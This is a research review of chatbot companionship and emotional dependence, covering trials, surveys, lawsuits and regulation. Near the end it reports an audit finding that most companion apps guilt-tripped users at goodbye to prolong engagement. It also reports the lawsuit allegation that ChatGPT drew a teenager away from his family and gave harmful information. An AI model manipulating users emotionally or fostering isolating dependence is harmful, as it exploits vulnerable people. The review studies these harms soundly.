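The same team's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary use. Software searched more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar feelings. Most users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey with 4,076 responses, very heavy users of voice mode were slightly more likely than other voice users to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

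In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people a week.

These rates can't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in crisis anyway. They are also very sensitive to mistakes by the software that produced them. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of a 0.15% rate.

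Surveys find that emotional use is much more common than these signs of trouble. A CRÉDOC (2026) survey in France found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI as a source of psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. Even among the 404 regular users of AI companions surveyed in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 15% used them daily, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour.

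### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's friendliness makes people attached to it. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that changes a language model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model's replies warmer, more personal and more focused on building a relationship, and subtracting it made them colder. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

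The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, warmth increased separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, by about 6 points. This distress grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

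The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This group reported much more separation distress than the rest, so their goodbyes probably reflected attachment and not only politeness.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 of a standard deviation, which makes a meaningful average benefit or harm unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 of a standard deviation.

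Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their separation distress rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. They calculate that one more person would fall into this category for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word for two trends in ratings, because a person fits the pattern if their distress rises from very low to low and their liking falls as the novelty wears off, even if they can easily stop using the chatbot.

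| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC News | 296 students, 2 weeks | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Better mood than journaling, but no fall in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 4 weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or usual behaviour | More loneliness and depressive feeling |
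| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | ChatGPT by text or voice, on different topics | Slightly lonelier with personal topics than with free choice |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot; personal topics or politics | No effect of warmth; slightly worse emotional health with personal topics |

In the three largest trials, people told to discuss personal matters did slightly worse on at least one measure of loneliness or mood. This is surprising because Pennebaker's writing exercises have been linked to benefits. Those exercises typically involve a few sessions about something important, whereas these trials asked for a personal conversation every day or every weekday, whether or not people had something they wanted to talk about. The results may apply less to someone who confides only when they need to.

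### Does disclosure lead to dependence?

Researchers often suggest that people confide in a chatbot because it is easy, feel closer to it as a result, and then come to depend on it. Some users in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) described a similar sequence, in which they told a companion about their problems, received support and kept returning for more. One said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI," because there seemed to be no one else to talk to. These accounts show that the sequence can happen, but people who become dependent for other reasons will also have told the chatbot a lot by then.

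It isn't clear that people confide more in a chatbot than in a person. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, found no difference between the two in how intimate participants thought their disclosures were. Chatbots may still receive more confidences overall because they are available at any hour, but an experiment with one conversation can't measure that effect.

There is better evidence that confiding makes people feel closer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to personal topics scored 3.5 points higher out of 100 on feeling understood than those assigned to politics, and 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot. They also grew more comfortable sharing personal information. But the measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and people who had spent the month talking about their problems were bound to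 score higher on that than people who had talked about politics.

Closeness also depends on what people think they are talking to. The Debrief describes an experiment in which deep conversation with an AI created more closeness than conversation with a person, but only when people didn't know it was an AI. According to Jang and colleagues, some studies found that chatbots that talked about themselves led users to share deeper feelings over time, but in another study even deep disclosure by the chatbot failed to create intimacy.

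The evidence that closeness leads to dependence is mostly correlational. Participants who felt more separation distress also expressed a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but their distress was not randomly assigned. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased both attachment and disclosure, and disclosure probably explains only part of the attachment. Warm versions raised comfort with disclosure by 2.5 points and separation distress by 6. Even if each extra point of comfort added a full point of distress, that would account for less than half of the increase in distress.

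A longer study also gives little support to the idea that disclosure starts the process. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who disclosed more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively or more for companionship, and were no more likely to still be using them. But people who used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more a year later. Confiding may therefore be more a result of heavy use than a cause of it.

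Only 37% of the original users returned for the second survey, and those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the study may still have missed people whose use became most extreme. Two surveys a year apart also can't detect an attachment that forms in a month and then fades.

### Are lonely people drawn to chatbots, or do chatbots make them lonely?

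Social use of chatbots may make people lonelier, and loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later felt more emotionally isolated. Those who felt less socially connected later increased their chatbot use.

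In Folk and Dunn's study, chatbot use predicted later loneliness as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a fall in social connection on a broader, more stable scale. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Zhang and colleagues propose that time with chatbots replaces time with people. In their second survey, people who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect of disclosure on wellbeing through this route was only −0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with others only in that survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Some users may already have had few people to see and turned to chatbots for that reason.

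Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This could be because companions harm isolated people, or because the unhappiest isolated people are more likely to turn to companions for support.

The French trial is the best evidence that chatbot conversations can make people lonelier, because participants' loneliness could not have affected who was told to have them. The trial doesn't show how much of the loneliness among people who choose a companion chatbot comes from using it.

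### Voice, faces and robots

In ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues found that most kinds of emotional language were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues assigned people to use voice or text, the text users disclosed more and their conversations were more emotional.

Much of this difference probably arises because people who already want company choose voice. This may also be why Karnam and colleagues found more companion-like exchanges in ChatGPT's voice mode. Fang and colleagues also suggest that typing is more private, since people nearby can't overhear it.

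Evidence about faces is weaker. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which both the mental health benefits and the damage to offline relationships were stronger when people used augmented reality (digital images placed in real surroundings) than when they used text. Peng, Qian and He (2026), in *When AI chatbots understand emotions*, found stronger emotional arousal and acceptance with voice and with a visible character than with text, and linked both reactions to greater disclosure. But they compared three products with different purposes, using Wysa for text, ChatGPT for voice and Replika for the character, so their 352 survey responses can't show whether the face or something else about Replika made the difference.

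No trial appears to have tested whether a robot makes people more dependent than a chatbot does. Participants in the longer studies of the robots Blossom and Pepper became more forthcoming, but those studies didn't set out to measure dependence. Researchers could test this by assigning people to the same language model as text, a voice, an animated character or a robot for several months and then taking it away. The goodbye test that Kirk and colleagues used would suit such a study because it doesn't rely on people admitting that they will miss a machine.

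### Children and older people

Around three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. Teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning how friendships work. A chatbot might also help some of them talk about things they would otherwise hide from everyone. All the trials in the table studied adults, so they don't measure either effect in teenagers.

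Older people who live alone and see few others might have more to gain. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and became less lonely. The attention participants received could also explain the change, so a firm conclusion would need a comparison group. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student trial, thinks companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people, who have fewer chances than students to meet someone new.

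Fang and colleagues found that older participants were slightly more dependent on ChatGPT after four weeks. The average age in their trial was 40, so this is weak evidence about people in their eighties. Someone who can't easily leave the house may depend on a chatbot and still be better off with it, provided it doesn't replace visits from other people.

### What courts have decided

Several families have sued AI companies after a child's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a harmful relationship before he died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

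This ruling decided whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which meant no jury would decide that question in those cases.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family and had given him harmful information. OpenAI denied responsibility. The complaint quotes long conversations from his account. These are much more direct evidence of what a chatbot told someone than a survey would be, but they can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

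These cases matter for safety even when causation is uncertain. A trial of thousands of people can show no average effect even though a few come to serious harm. Researchers also exclude or closely monitor people at high risk. A company doesn't need proof that its chatbot increases the suicide rate to make sure the chatbot never gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice.

### Laws, reminders and redesigned chatbots

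California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

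New York has required similar crisis procedures since November 2025, along with regular reminders to users of all ages that the companion isn't human. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders included no accusation that the companies had broken the law.

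A reminder to take a break that appears every three hours will probably reach few people, because more than 90% of regular users in the MIT Media Lab survey reported sessions of less than an hour. Teenagers may have longer sessions, but someone who confides in a companion for 40 minutes every night could become very attached without ever seeing the reminder.

Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may not do much either. The experiment described by The Debrief suggests an AI label can reduce closeness in a first conversation, but many people become attached to a companion they know is artificial. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study of an online community for people with AI partners, some of whom grieved when a company replaced the model behind their companion.

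Companies have introduced their own measures. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Age limits depend on identifying users' ages correctly, and a teenager who loses access to one app can move to another with fewer protections.

OpenAI has also trained its models to encourage contact with other people and to avoid strengthening unhealthy attachment. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. This is evidence that training changed the model's replies, but not that users became less dependent, because the tests did not follow people over time. *CoMPASS* has a similar limit. It tests whether chatbots reinforce the pattern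 in conversations where a user becomes isolated and almost totally dependent.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, reducing a chatbot's warmth lowered attachment without making people find it less helpful. However, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Withholding the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, so turning memory off may protect people's privacy more than it prevents dependence.

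Companies could also make companion apps easier to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty, and this kept people engaged for longer. The same review reports that in the four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, so companion chatbots need not be unusually hard to give up. A company could test its own chatbot by removing guilt-inducing farewells for a random group of users and checking, several months later, how often they use the app and how much time they spend with other people.
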